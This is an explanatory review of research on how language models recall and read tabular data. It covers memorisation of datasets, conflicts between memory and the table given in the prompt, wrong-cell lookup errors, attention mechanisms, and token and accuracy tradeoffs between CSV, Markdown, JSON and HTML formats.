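A direct test would train one model on a set of numbers in tables and another on the same numbers in sentences, then compare what they recall. No published study appears to have done this. The closest studies replace the table with some other structured text.

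Moiseev, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *SKILL*, compared sentences with triples, which are bare statements such as "Pulp Fiction, award received, Palme d'Or". They took 35.7 million triples from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and a set of sentences that other researchers had generated from the same triples. They trained copies of Google's T5 model on one or the other, mixed half and half with ordinary web text, and then fine-tuned each copy on question answering. These are the percentages of exact matches for the largest version, with 11 billion parameters:

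| Test | No added facts | Triples | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreebaseQA | 45.0 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| WikiHop | 24.8 | 27.7 | 26.3 |
| TriviaQA | 42.2 | 43.5 | 43.0 |
| NaturalQuestions | 32.3 | 32.7 | 32.6 |

Moiseev and colleagues conclude that triples are as good as sentences, but their comparison is not very sensitive because neither kind of text added more than 3 points to any of these scores. Training a T5 model on a small film database of 134,741 triples, with about 380 passes through the data, produced a larger gain, raising its accuracy on simple questions from 24.5% to 71.5%. A model can evidently learn to answer questions from structured text, at least after this much repetition. He, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, likewise found that training on 46 million triples improved later question answering, but they didn't train a model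 on sentences for comparison.

Unlike a table row, a triple always puts the subject right next to the value. This probably matters, because models recalled birth dates better when they were in that position. The good results with triples are therefore compatible with poor recall from wide tables. The tests also covered general trivia and were not chosen to measure memory for numbers.

In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) got a less favourable result for structured text. They had GPT-4o invent 100 events, list the people, places and other details of each in an outline, and write documents from the outlines in five styles, such as news articles and blog posts. They then trained existing models on either the outlines or the documents. Training on the outlines produced the smallest improvement on multiple-choice questions, even though the models had memorised the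 outlines almost completely.

The two training sets differed in too many ways for this to be good evidence against tables. There were far fewer outlines, so the models went through them many more times, and the wording varied less. Outlines are not tables, either. The models also improved on questions about events that Kirchenbauer and colleagues had left out of training, so some of the improvement must have come from picking up the general style of the invented material.

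### Datasets that models know by heart

Some tables are so common on the web that models can reproduce them number for number. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) devised four tests for such memorization and applied them to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. In the first, they gave the model the opening rows of a CSV file and asked for the next ones. In the second, they gave it rows from a random place in the file and asked for the row that followed. In the third, they removed one highly distinctive value from a random row and asked the model to fill it in. In the fourth, they asked only for the first token of the next row, so that they could compare the model's answer with a statistical guess.

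GPT-4's results on two of the tests were:

| Dataset | Next row correct | Missing value correct |
|---|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | 125 of 136 | not tested |
| Titanic (passengers) | 222 of 250 | 236 of 250 |
| Diabetes (patients) | 79 of 250 | 243 of 250 |
| Adult Income (census records) | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 |

The missing value in the diabetes data is a decimal such as 0.187, which could not plausibly be guessed correctly 243 times. For Adult Income, GPT-4 reproduced the opening rows of the file but none of the randomly chosen rows. Opening rows often appear in programming notebooks online, so a test that uses only those rows can overestimate how much of the file a model has memorised.

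The gap between the two diabetes scores is consistent with the biography experiments. The model nearly always produced the missing number when the prompt contained the rest of the patient's row. The gap isn't proof, because producing a whole row is harder and a single wrong digit makes it wrong. But a parent asking about a dose has no row to include as a cue, and Bordt and colleagues did not test whether GPT-4 could answer a plain question about one of these patients.

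Memorised tables also make models look more capable than they are. Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-4 twenty example rows and asked it to predict an outcome for a new one. It predicted whether Titanic passengers survived with 96% accuracy, against 79% for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Its accuracy fell to 82% when they changed digits by about 1% and disguised the names and ticket numbers, which hardly affects the prediction problem. It fell to 80% when they also renamed the columns and rounded the numbers. Across five memorised datasets, all these changes together lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points on average. Accuracy showed no such drop on datasets published after the model's training.

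A model may answer questions about a famous table correctly by recalling the numbers from training instead of reading the table. Unpublished tables, or published ones with altered values, give a fairer test of how well a model reads tables.

### When the remembered number differs from the table

Memorized numbers do more harm when the table has changed since the version the model saw in training. The model's answer depends on its parameters as well as the prompt, so it can answer 250 mg from an old dosing guide even when the prompt contains the current guide, which lists 300 mg.

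Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, tested this by changing values in a football database. They swapped facts such as countries' capitals and clubs' stadiums, and slightly altered players' heights and birth dates. The 214 questions came in two versions, one for the real database and one for the altered one. The prompt contained the tables as CSV and an instruction to use only those tables. Some questions required looking up a single cell, while others required linking tables, for example from a player to a country to its capital. The hardest also involved counting, comparing or ordering events.

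The percentages of correct answers, with real values first and altered values second, were as follows for four of the ten models:

| Model | One table | Linked tables | Linked tables with further reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 98 → 100 | 95 → 89 | 95 → 89 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100 → 100 | 95 → 85 | 77 → 58 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98 → 97 | 90 → 70 | 66 → 55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 89 → 69 | 78 → 35 | 41 → 31 |

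For simple lookup, the stronger models followed the table almost every time. This is reassuring for the question about the 20 kg dose, but there were only 61 lookup questions. A perfect score on 61 is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 5%. The risk grows when the user gives a brand name and the model must first find the active ingredient in another table. GPT-5.4-Mini lost 8 of 79 answers on linked tables and 14 of 74 on the hardest questions.

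Memory is a plausible explanation for these losses, but Wang and Liu have not fully established it. They read the models' explanations and found that many cited real-world facts instead of the values shown. They did not check how often the wrong answers matched the real values, or whether the models could give those values without the tables. Swapping also leaves the real value elsewhere in the database. If the row that now contains it is in the prompt, a remembered answer can be identical to a value read from the wrong row. They also did not report results for numerical answers separately, so the size of the effect on numbers such as doses is unknown.

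It is also hard to predict how strongly a model relies on memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that the wording of the question can change this reliance substantially, and that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant increases it in some model families and decreases it in others. A developer can find out which values are at risk by asking each question once without the table. If the model answers 250 mg without the table, and again when the prompt includes a new table with a different value, memory is the likely source of the error.

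## How a lookup returns the wrong cell

Even in a simple lookup, a model can take its answer from the table in the prompt rather than from memory and still return a value from the wrong row or column.

### Finding one dose, step by step

Suppose someone has the dose table in CSV and wants the single dose at 20 kg. They find the row where the weight is 20. They see in the first line of the file that `single_dose_mg` is the second column, so they go back to the row, count to the second entry and read 300.

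In this row-major text, the row is easy to find because the 20 is next to the rest of its row. Finding the column depends on counting, because nothing beside the 300 marks it as a single dose. Someone who counts one place too far reads 1,200, the daily maximum.

In column-major text, the easy and hard steps change places:

```
weight_kg: 10 20 30 40
single_dose_mg: 150 300 450 600
```

The column name now comes directly before the doses, but the reader has to notice that 20 is the second weight and then take the second dose. Counting one place too far gives 450, the dose for a 30 kg child.

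Counting columns is harder in a wide table than in a narrow one. In row-major text with 40 columns, a reader may have to find that a name is 27th in the header and then count to the 27th entry of the right row.

A lookup can also reach the wrong row without a miscount. The dose table contains 20 twice, once as a weight in kg and once as the volume in ml for 40 kg. A model that matches the 20 in the question to the volume reads the 40 kg row and answers 600, twice the correct dose.

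### The same tables in both orders

To test how much the order matters, Ma and colleagues generated tables of 256 cells in five shapes, from 64 rows by 4 columns to 4 rows by 64 columns. Each question gave a value in one column and asked for the value in another column of the same row.

Each shape had 300 tables. Every table appeared once in row-major and once in column-major form, with the same question, for a total of 3,000 prompts per model. The row-major prompts listed all the column names once at the top. The column-major prompts put each name directly before its own values, as in the example above. The three models were small, with about 3 to 4 billion parameters each.

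The better order depended on the shape of the table. These are the leads in percentage points:

| Model | 64 rows, 4 columns | 16 rows, 16 columns | 4 rows, 64 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | row-major by 42.3 | row-major by 1.3 | column-major by 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | row-major by 51.7 | row-major by 6.0 | column-major by 35.0 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | row-major by 54.0 | column-major by 17.7 | column-major by 59.0 |

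Chance does not plausibly explain the differences on the tallest and widest tables, because every 95% interval there is at least 29 points from zero. The two Qwen differences on square tables could be due to chance.

People usually give tables to models row by row, and models often do worse as the number of columns grows. These results suggest that the order of the text causes much of this difficulty, since the same wide tables were far easier for models in column-major form.

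The models were still unreliable with the better order. Qwen2.5-Coder scored about 49% on tall tables in row-major text and about 42% on wide tables in column-major text.

### Where the wrong answers came from

Ma and colleagues could trace each wrong answer to its cell because no value appeared twice in a table. With wide tables in row-major text, Qwen2.5-Coder's answer came from the correct row 69.0% of the time but from the correct column only 4.0% of the time, and it came from the correct cell 2.7% of the time. With tall tables in column-major text, its answer came from the correct column 77.0% of the time, the correct row 7.0%, and the correct cell 6.7%.

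Those figures overlap, because an exactly right answer counts towards both the row and the column. Separating them gives the following percentages:

| Answer | Row-major, 4 rows by 64 columns | Column-major, 64 rows by 4 columns |
|---|---|---|
| Correct cell | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Right row, wrong column | 66.3 | 0.3 |
| Right column, wrong row | 1.3 | 70.3 |
| Wrong row and column, or no value from the table | 29.7 | 22.7 |

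When the model reached the right row of a wide table, it picked the right column about 4% of the time (2.7 out of 69.0). A random choice among the 64 columns would be right 1.6% of the time, so the model was close to guessing. The other two models showed the same reversal between the two orders.

At least 95% of the Qwen models' replies contained a value from the table, so nearly all would have passed a simple check that the number appears there. In a wide dose table, most of the wrong answers would be figures for the right body weight but from the wrong column.

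### Distance or counting?

Ma and colleagues call their explanation relational locality. They propose that a model recovers a relation more reliably when the text keeps the related items together than when the text separates them and the model has to match positions.

The word "locality" suggests that distance is the problem, but a rough calculation points to counting instead. In row-major text with R rows and C columns, the average number of entries between a cell and its column name is

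$$\frac{C(R+1)}{2} - 1$$

The distance comes to 129 entries for the tall tables and 159 for the wide ones. Although these distances are similar, Qwen2.5-Coder was right about 49% of the time on the tall tables and 2.7% on the wide ones. The number of positions the model has to tell apart differs much more, with 4 in the tall tables and 64 in the wide ones.

Column-major text allows an even cleaner comparison of tall and wide tables because an average of 107 entries separates the known value from the answer in both, if the known and requested columns fall at random. Accuracy was still 6.7% for tall tables and about 42% for wide ones.

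In a further experiment with 16 table shapes, writing a table column by column helped only when each column name was beside its values. Ma and colleagues added a third version, which wrote the values column by column but listed all the names at the top. Across all shapes, accuracy was 6.0% for this version, 36.4% for column-major text with each name beside its values, and 34.0% for row-major text.

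The order can change the score greatly, but which order does better depends on the table's shape, so the averages are close (36.4% and 34.0%). With 4 rows and 32 columns, column-major text with adjacent names scored 58.0% and row-major text scored 8.0%. With 32 rows and 4 columns, the column-major text scored 21.3% and the row-major text 52.0%.

In the same experiment, doubling the number of columns in row-major text cut the odds of a right answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by 59%, and doubling the number of rows cut them by 20%. In column-major text with adjacent names, doubling the columns cut the odds by 29%, and doubling the rows cut them by 59%.

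To test whether the pattern extends beyond tables, Ma and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Coder lists of labelled items such as "Red=apple" and asked which item two groups had in common. They kept the items the same but split each group into more and more separate pieces. With 16 items per group, accuracy fell from 33% when each group was in one piece to 11% when the groups were fully mixed. With 8 items, it fell from 36% to 24%. Keeping related items together therefore seems to help somewhat even when the task involves no column counting.

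There are several reasons for caution in applying all this to real tables:

- The tables were synthetic. Repeated values in real tables may make lookups harder, while meaningful column names may make them easier.
- The known value was of a visibly different type from the others, which probably made the row easier to find than it would be in a table full of similar numbers.
- Ma and colleagues had planned to use Mistral-7B as the third model but ran Phi-3.5 Mini instead. They also discarded one set of tests after discovering that its prompts repeated the known value beside every cell.

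The paper does not identify a mechanism inside the models. For exact lookups in working systems, Ma and colleagues recommend using a database query or similar code where possible, so that the model doesn't have to count.

### Do larger models make the same mistakes?

Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison on a leading 2026 model. Newer models do much better on easy lookups, as GPT-5.4-Mini's perfect score on Wang and Liu's single-table questions showed. Evidence from other tasks suggests that rows, columns and layout can still cause problems.

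Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NEEDLEINATABLE*, asked for cells in two ways. Some questions gave a position, such as the third row and fourth column. Others described the content, such as the result on a certain date. The test used 750 tables, including some with several levels of headings. These are the average percentages of correct answers for tables given as text:

| Model | Question gives the position | Question describes the content |
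|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.2 | 65.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 9.5 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 68.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 35.4 | 49.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.9 | 81.0 |

All five models did better when the question described the content. Wang, Zheng and colleagues infer that models find a cell by matching words in the question to a row and a column, and track the table's layout less reliably. That would fit the trouble models had with counting in Ma and colleagues' wide tables. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, was much better than the others at finding positions.

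The models probably misread cells less often than the content scores suggest. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and the researchers kept only those for which its most common answer over several attempts matched the intended cell. GPT-4o then scored 68.3% on a sample of these questions, so some of the failures may come from variation between attempts or from the scoring.

In tables from 8 by 8 to 32 by 32 cells, models including GPT-4o found cells in the first and last rows more reliably than cells in the middle rows.

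Ahsan and colleagues tested two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, on numbered rows and columns in images of tables. Both scored between 93% and 98% at retrieving a column by its number, but neither scored above 6% for rows.

These models could tell rows apart and still give wrong answers, because the prompt told them to leave out the heading and start counting at 0. A model that reads every row correctly but counts the heading as a row will return the wrong one each time. Removing these instructions raised GPT-5.2's score on another task with coordinates by 52.7 points. A parent who asks about a 20 kg child gives no row number, so this particular confusion would not arise.

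Layout also affected recent models in a test where they had to spot data errors relevant to a question. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) compared wide and compact layouts with the same contents. With the wide layout, the share of errors that models found was lower by 16.2 percentage points for a Qwen model, 9.6 for a MiniMax model and 7.9 for a GPT model. All three also found more errors when the important rows were near the end of the table than when they were near the beginning, with the GPT model's share rising from 43.9% to 60.6%. Spotting a faulty value is a different task from looking one up, but both require the model to find the relevant cells.

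Even the order of a table's rows and columns can change a model's answer. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Order*, shuffled rows and columns but kept each value with its heading and the rest of its row. They left out questions whose answers depend on the order, such as those about the first row. A random shuffle sometimes made a model answer incorrectly.

They also built a method that searches for the most damaging order, and it lowered accuracy further. The dose table's rows and columns can be ordered in 576 ways if the headings stay at the top, and a model might read 570 of them correctly and fail on six. Such a search would look for those six, so its results are weak evidence of how often a model misreads an ordinary table. The shuffles do provide causal evidence that order affects accuracy, because only the order changed.

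### Misread cells in ordinary answers

Most questions about tables require more than one lookup, and a model can misread a cell during any of them. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) counted how often this happens in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, using another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to check whether each response cited a wrong value or left out values it needed. In one example, a model read from the wrong column and gave the name of the awarding organisation as the award.

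On WikiTableQuestions, 14.0% of Qwen3-8B's responses contained at least one such error, compared with 46.5% for Llama 4 Scout and 5.7% for gpt-oss-20b, the most accurate model in the test. Yang and colleagues did not report separate rates for wrong rows and wrong columns. In their manual check, the judge was right 92.7% of the time. Its error rate of about 7% is higher than the rate it measured for gpt-oss-20b, so the lowest figures are uncertain.

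The final answer was still right in 46.9% of the flawed Qwen3-8B responses. For example, a model asked which of two doses is larger can misread 1,200 as 1,800 and still choose correctly. A test that scores only final answers misses such errors, which could matter when a user relies on the figures in the explanation.

Telling Qwen3-8B not to miscite or omit anything reduced its rate of these errors only from 14.0% to 12.5%. Long reasoning didn't reliably correct them either. Yang and colleagues found that after a first mistake, a model often repeated it, relying more on its own earlier text than on the table.

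Some table layouts make it especially easy to read the wrong column. *Beyond Linearization* (2026) describes a leading model failing on a table with two lists side by side, under the headings Year, Name, Year and Name. The model did not follow the order within the correct list. This is a single example and gives no error rate. A dose table printed in two blocks to save space would have the same problem, because the heading "Single dose" would no longer identify one column.

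### What happens inside the model

Models use a mechanism called attention to take information from earlier tokens. For each token i, the model gives every earlier token j a weight:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here q and k are lists of d numbers that the model computes from the tokens. The weights for token i add up to 1, and a larger weight means token j contributes more, other things being equal. The model does this calculation in many parallel units, called attention heads, in each layer.

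Researchers can record these weights while a model reads a table. Wang, Zheng and colleagues saw attention concentrate sometimes on cells in the same column and sometimes on cells in the same row. A model could plausibly combine the two patterns to find the cell where a row and a column meet. But the patterns are only correlations, and showing that they produce the answer would require changing them and observing a different answer.

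Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) did make such a change, although a crude one, in *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*. They observed that attention spreads over the whole table in the early layers and narrows to a few cells in the middle layers. They then blocked all attention to the table in one quarter of the layers at a time, in five models. Blocking it in either the first or the second quarter lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 points. Blocking it in the last quarter had a small effect on Llama-family models but a severe one on Qwen-family models.

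This causal result shows that the models need access to the table in the earlier layers. It does not show how they choose a cell, because blocking the whole table removes the right row, the wrong rows and the headings together.

Their evidence about individual cells is correlational. For each of 200 lookup questions, they listed the 20 cells that received the most attention in layers 10 to 15. When the correct cell was on the list, Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly 65.6% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 71.2%. When the models were wrong, the correct cell was missing from the list 52.8% of the time for Llama and 74.4% for Qwen.

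A list of 20 is lenient because it would include every cell in the dose table, which has only 20 cells, counting its headings. Nearly half of Llama's errors occurred even though the correct cell was on the list, so attending to a cell does not guarantee that the model returns its value.

Wang, Qin and colleagues also compared the heads that are most active on tables with retrieval heads, which earlier research found copy relevant text from the prompt into the answer. The two groups largely overlapped, even in models trained specially on tables. Models may therefore use the same heads to read tables and to find facts in ordinary text. This, too, is a correlation, and the comparison relies on heat maps, with no numerical measure of the overlap. A stronger test would switch off the shared heads and check whether lookups fail.

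Some of the sensitivity to row order may come from the direction in which models process text. In an ordinary language model, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. Diffusion language models fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text, and each token can draw on the tokens both before and after it. *From Table to Cell* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a system called TABALIGN, compared the two kinds of model on 1,600 human-checked examples in which each cell was labeled as relevant or irrelevant to the question.

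They scored attention by AUROC, which here is the chance that a relevant cell received more attention than an irrelevant one. They also reordered the rows five times to see how much this score varied.

| Model | Can draw on both sides | AUROC | Variation when rows move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | no | 0.623 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | no | 0.628 | 0.123 |
| DiffuLLaMA-7B | yes | 0.639 | 0.123 |
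| LLaDA-8B | yes | 0.677 | 0.074 |
| ModernBERT (149 million parameters) | yes | 0.569 | 0.046 |

LLaDA-8B had the highest score and varied less than the two Qwen models. This is a correlation across a handful of models that also differ in training data and other ways. DiffuLLaMA, which began as an ordinary model and later learned to use context on both sides, was no steadier than Qwen3-VL. ModernBERT was the steadiest, but its score was not far above the 0.5 of random attention, so steadiness alone is not very useful. None of the scores is high, and they measure where the models attended, not whether the models returned the right value.

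Lookups in wide row-major tables seem to fail at counting, and there is some evidence of how a model keeps count. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examined features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. Features are patterns of internal activity that respond to something specific in the text. In 20 synthetic Markdown tables, some features became active at the separators of a particular row, and others at the separators of a particular column. The model therefore carries some information about row and column numbers, at least in Markdown.

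In their main experiments, the model counted the characters in a line of prose. Features for higher counts responded to wider ranges of counts, so the model represented large counts less precisely. The researchers saw a similar geometry for row and column numbers in larger tables. If models also represent those numbers less precisely as they grow, they would confuse the 40th and 41st columns more easily than the second and third. That would fit the errors in wide row-major tables, but it is a conjecture, and the evidence comes from different models and text.

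In the paper, Gurnee and colleagues ran causal tests only on the character count, not on tables. Replacing the model's internal count with the value for another line length changed whether the model started a new line. The equivalent test for a table would replace the internal signal for the second column with the one for the third while the model looks up the single dose at 20 kg. If the answer changed from 300 to 1,200, that would be good evidence that this signal selects the column.

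## Choosing a text format for tables in a prompt

Small models often return a figure from the wrong column when they read a wide table row by row, so anyone who puts tables into prompts has good reason to choose the format deliberately. This means weighing accuracy against the number of tokens. The best format may also depend on the table's shape, whether it has nested headings, and the model.

Published rankings are of limited help. Sui et al. and Singha et al. tested now-obsolete models in 2023 and ranked the formats differently. More recent comparisons still disagree, though mostly over differences of a few percentage points.

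### What each format costs in tokens

Developers usually pay for every token a model reads. Three recent papers counted the tokens for the same tables in several formats. Ezzakri, Piovesan and colleagues (2026), in *TeleTables*, used tables from telecommunications standards. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TQA-Bench*, used samples from databases with two to six linked tables. Kim, Kang and Jung (2026), in *LTEM*, used small synthetic tables. These are the average token counts:

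| Source | CSV | Markdown | JSON | HTML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ezzakri and colleagues, one table | – | 707 | 893 | 1,224 |
| Qiu and colleagues, one small database | 3,730 | 5,400 | 5,750 | 10,500 |
| Kim and colleagues, one table | 149 | 217 | – | 392 |

CSV used 31% fewer tokens than Markdown in both papers that measured it, and HTML used 1.7 to 1.9 times as many as Markdown. Some of the largest databases in TQA-Bench exceeded 128,000 tokens in HTML, which is too long for many models.

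The token saving is smaller when tables make up only part of the prompt, presumably because the surrounding prose is the same length in either format. On questions about financial documents, *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026) reports that Markdown used 8% to 17% fewer tokens than HTML, with similar accuracy.

A shorter format can even cost more when the model works as an agent, taking many steps and using tools. In *OfficeQA Pro*, Opsahl-Ong, Singhvi and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same documents with tables in HTML or Markdown. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview cost an average of $1.13 per question with HTML and $1.71 with Markdown, and it used slightly more tools with Markdown. For GPT-5.4, the costs were almost the same ($6.13 with HTML and $6.03 with Markdown).

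Kim and colleagues score each format by dividing its accuracy by the length of the prompt, which puts CSV well ahead of HTML. This ratio is a poor guide for a table of doses, because switching to a format that halved both the prompt's length and the number of right answers would leave the score unchanged.

### What recent comparisons found

Opsahl-Ong and colleagues tested the same agent with 11 models on 133 hard questions about US Treasury Bulletins spanning nearly a century. Most tables in the bulletins have nested headings, so for Markdown the researchers joined the levels into one long name, such as "Sept 30, 1990 > Currency > Total". HTML did better with seven models and Markdown with three, and the two formats tied with one.

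Seven models scored higher with HTML than with Markdown, but five of them did so by only one or two questions, each worth 0.75 percentage points. Markdown's leads were larger. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 12 more questions correctly with Markdown (55.6% against 46.6%), Gemini 3 Flash six more and Claude Sonnet 4.5 three more. More models did better with HTML, but the average score was slightly higher with Markdown, 43.5% against 43.1%.

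Ezzakri and colleagues put a single table in the prompt with each of 500 multiple-choice questions. They took 16 answers from each model and scored the most common one. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | HTML | JSON | Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 92.0 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 85.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 85.6 | 85.4 | 84.0 |
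| Gemma-27B | 81.0 | 77.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.8 | 80.0 | 80.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 |

HTML was best for five of the seven models. The other two, both Llama models, did best with Markdown, but only by two and three questions over HTML. Giving the same table twice, in JSON and in Markdown, raised Llama-3.1-8B's score to 62.6%. The best pair of formats raised Qwen3-32B's score by only 0.6 points, so the extra tokens seem worthwhile mainly for weak models.

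Qiu and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They recommend Markdown, which had the highest overall score in almost every comparison, but they tested formats on only three models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their benchmark mixes lookup with counting, sums and harder statistics. Looking only at the questions that ask for a single value, with the smallest databases, gives these percentages:

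| Model | Markdown | CSV | HTML | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86 | 75 | 82 | 61 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 87 | 88 | 81 | 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 86 | 87 | 82 | 65 |

For lookup, CSV did as well as Markdown with two of the three models. With Qwen2.5-7B, Markdown scored 11 points above CSV on the smallest databases but 14 points below it on the largest (44% against 58%). JSON consistently scored 21 to 28 points below Markdown.

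Kim and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between most formats. They tested five large models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 4,356 questions about 1,089 tables, and ran every test three times. The formats included MultiMarkdown, which allows some merged cells, and their own LTEM, which adds explicit marks for merged cells and nested headings to Markdown. Exact-match accuracy was 81.3% for LTEM, 81.2% for HTML, 81.0% for both Markdown and MultiMarkdown, and 80.8% for CSV. LaTeX, which many scientific papers use, scored 77.7%. Models declined to answer in fewer than 0.5% of cases with any format.

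In *TABQAWORLD*, Kwok, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model that reads a table over several steps. The model scored one point higher with JSON than with Markdown on WikiTableQuestions (72.2% against 71.2%) and MMQA (59.4% against 58.4%). On MMTU, a newer and harder set than WikiTableQuestions, it scored higher with Markdown (36.4% against 30.3%).

### Why the rankings conflict

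Many of these differences are small enough to be chance. When a model answers the same n questions in two formats, only the questions it gets right in one format and wrong in the other tell them apart. If b questions are right only in the first format and c only in the second, then

$$\text{difference} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

If the two formats gave different outcomes on 25 of the 500 telecom questions, the standard error of the difference in scores would be 1 point, and HTML's leads over Markdown of 1.2 to 2.0 points would be one to two standard errors. If outcomes differed on 27 of the 133 Treasury questions, the standard error would be 3.9 points. Markdown's 9-point lead with Claude Opus 4.5 would then be 2.3 standard errors, and one result of that size among 11 models is not very surprising. Kwok, Wang and colleagues report standard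 deviations of about 3 points, so their 1-point gaps between JSON and Markdown are too small to distinguish from noise.

The same format name can also refer to different text. In the Treasury test, the "Markdown" tables included every heading level in each column name, which an ordinary converter might not do. Qiu and colleagues wrote all their tables with pandas, a Python library for tables. By default, pandas writes JSON column by column and labels each value with its row number, instead of writing one record per row. If they kept that default, their poor scores for JSON are weak evidence about records such as `{"weight_kg": 20, "single_dose_mg": 300}`.

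The best format can also depend on the table. When Kim and colleagues repeated their test with the same models on HiTab, a set of real tables with nested headings, LaTeX moved from last place to second. CSV had been 0.4 points behind HTML on the synthetic tables, but was 2.9 points behind on HiTab (26.6% against 29.5%). Much of that gap may come from how the models worded their answers, because on a looser score that compares only the numbers in the answers, CSV got 51.5% and HTML 51.9%. Someone who needs a number from a table with nested headings may therefore lose very little by using CSV instead of HTML.

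The formats may have nearly tied on the synthetic tables because Kim and colleagues kept a question only if two small models both gave the expected answer. This filter removed faulty questions, but also many of the hard ones on which the formats might have differed. The tables were also small. Those with a single row of ordinary headings averaged between five and six rows and between three and four columns.

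LaTeX scored 3.6 points below LTEM on average across the five models, mostly because of Qwen3-235B. Over three runs, that model answered 2,377 questions correctly only with LTEM and 398 only with LaTeX. The gap between those counts is 84% of the net difference across all five models, and without Qwen3-235B the deficit would be about 0.7 points. Part of the deficit also came from replies that the scoring program could not interpret, which made up 2.7% of all replies with LaTeX and about 0.1% with the other formats.

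Finally, multiple-choice questions can hide wrong-column errors, which matter most in a lookup and are the typical error in wide row-major tables. For questions about a single value, the wrong options in TQA-Bench are other values from the same column. For the single dose at 20 kg, they would be 150, 450 and 600. A model that counted one column too far and got 1,200 would not find it among the options, and might look again or guess correctly. The benchmark can still detect wrong-row errors, because the options include values from other rows.

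### Do models prefer the format they were trained on?

Several papers attribute a model's best format to its training data. Ezzakri and colleagues suggest that training on web pages biased most models towards HTML, and that Llama's training biased it towards Markdown, but they did not test either idea. The idea about Llama fits poorly with Meta's account, which says the developers of Llama 3 removed all Markdown markers from their web text. Llama may still have seen plenty of Markdown in code repositories or in its later training as an assistant, but nobody outside Meta can easily check.

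The format that works best can also change between versions of a model. In the Treasury test, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with Markdown, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better with HTML. The training data may have changed between versions, or the differences may be due to chance.

The Qwen models in TQA-Bench provide a somewhat better comparison. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had extra training on code, where data files are common. On the smallest databases, it scored 7.0 points higher overall than ordinary Qwen2.5-7B with CSV and 1.9 points lower with Markdown, as one would expect if familiarity with CSV helped. But JSON is also common in code, and with JSON the coding model scored 4.4 points lower on the same databases, though it scored higher on the next two database sizes.

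Fine-tuning seems able to change which table format works best for a model. When Ezzakri and colleagues compared formats and combinations of formats, Qwen2.5-7B did best with JSON. TableGPT2-7B, which other developers trained from this base on business tables, did best with plain text. Table-R1-Zero-7B, trained from the same base by rewarding correct answers, did best with HTML, as did a version that Ezzakri and colleagues trained on telecom material. These models differ in much more than the formats in their training data, and some of the margins may be tiny.

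The most direct test comes from Varriale, Cucumides and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Bridges for Multi-Table Question Answering*. They built a system called GRAB that gives a language model a second view of the tables alongside the text. It works as follows:

1. A fixed program turns the tables into a graph, with a node for every row, column and distinct value. Each row connects to the values in it, and columns that link two tables share a node.
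2. A small neural network passes information along these connections, so that related rows and columns influence one another.
3. A second small network reads the question and compresses the graph into a fixed number of vectors, called soft tokens, which go in front of the ordinary prompt.
4. The language model answers from the soft tokens and the table's text together.

Training updates only the two small networks, which have 91 million parameters in total, and leaves the language model unchanged. The graph stores numbers only as ranges, so a dose of 300 mg might share a node with one of 310 mg, and the model still has to get the exact figure from the text.

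Varriale and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they changed only the text format at test time, even though the graph stayed the same. Accuracy largely recovered when they used the new format in training as well. The small networks had apparently learned to produce soft tokens that worked well next to one particular kind of text. This is good evidence that training on a single format can create a dependence on it. It does not show that a language model performs better with the formats in its original training data, because the experiment did not vary that training.

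In Li and colleagues' experiment with web training text, by contrast, much of the skill carried over between formats. Their result concerns which training makes a model better at reading tables overall, while the GRAB result concerns how one trained system responds when its input changes. Both can hold if training produces a general skill at matching values to headings and a smaller, more specific reliance on familiar separators. Web training, with billions of tokens in many layouts, would build mostly the general skill. Training a small add-on on one format would do little to build skills that work in other formats.

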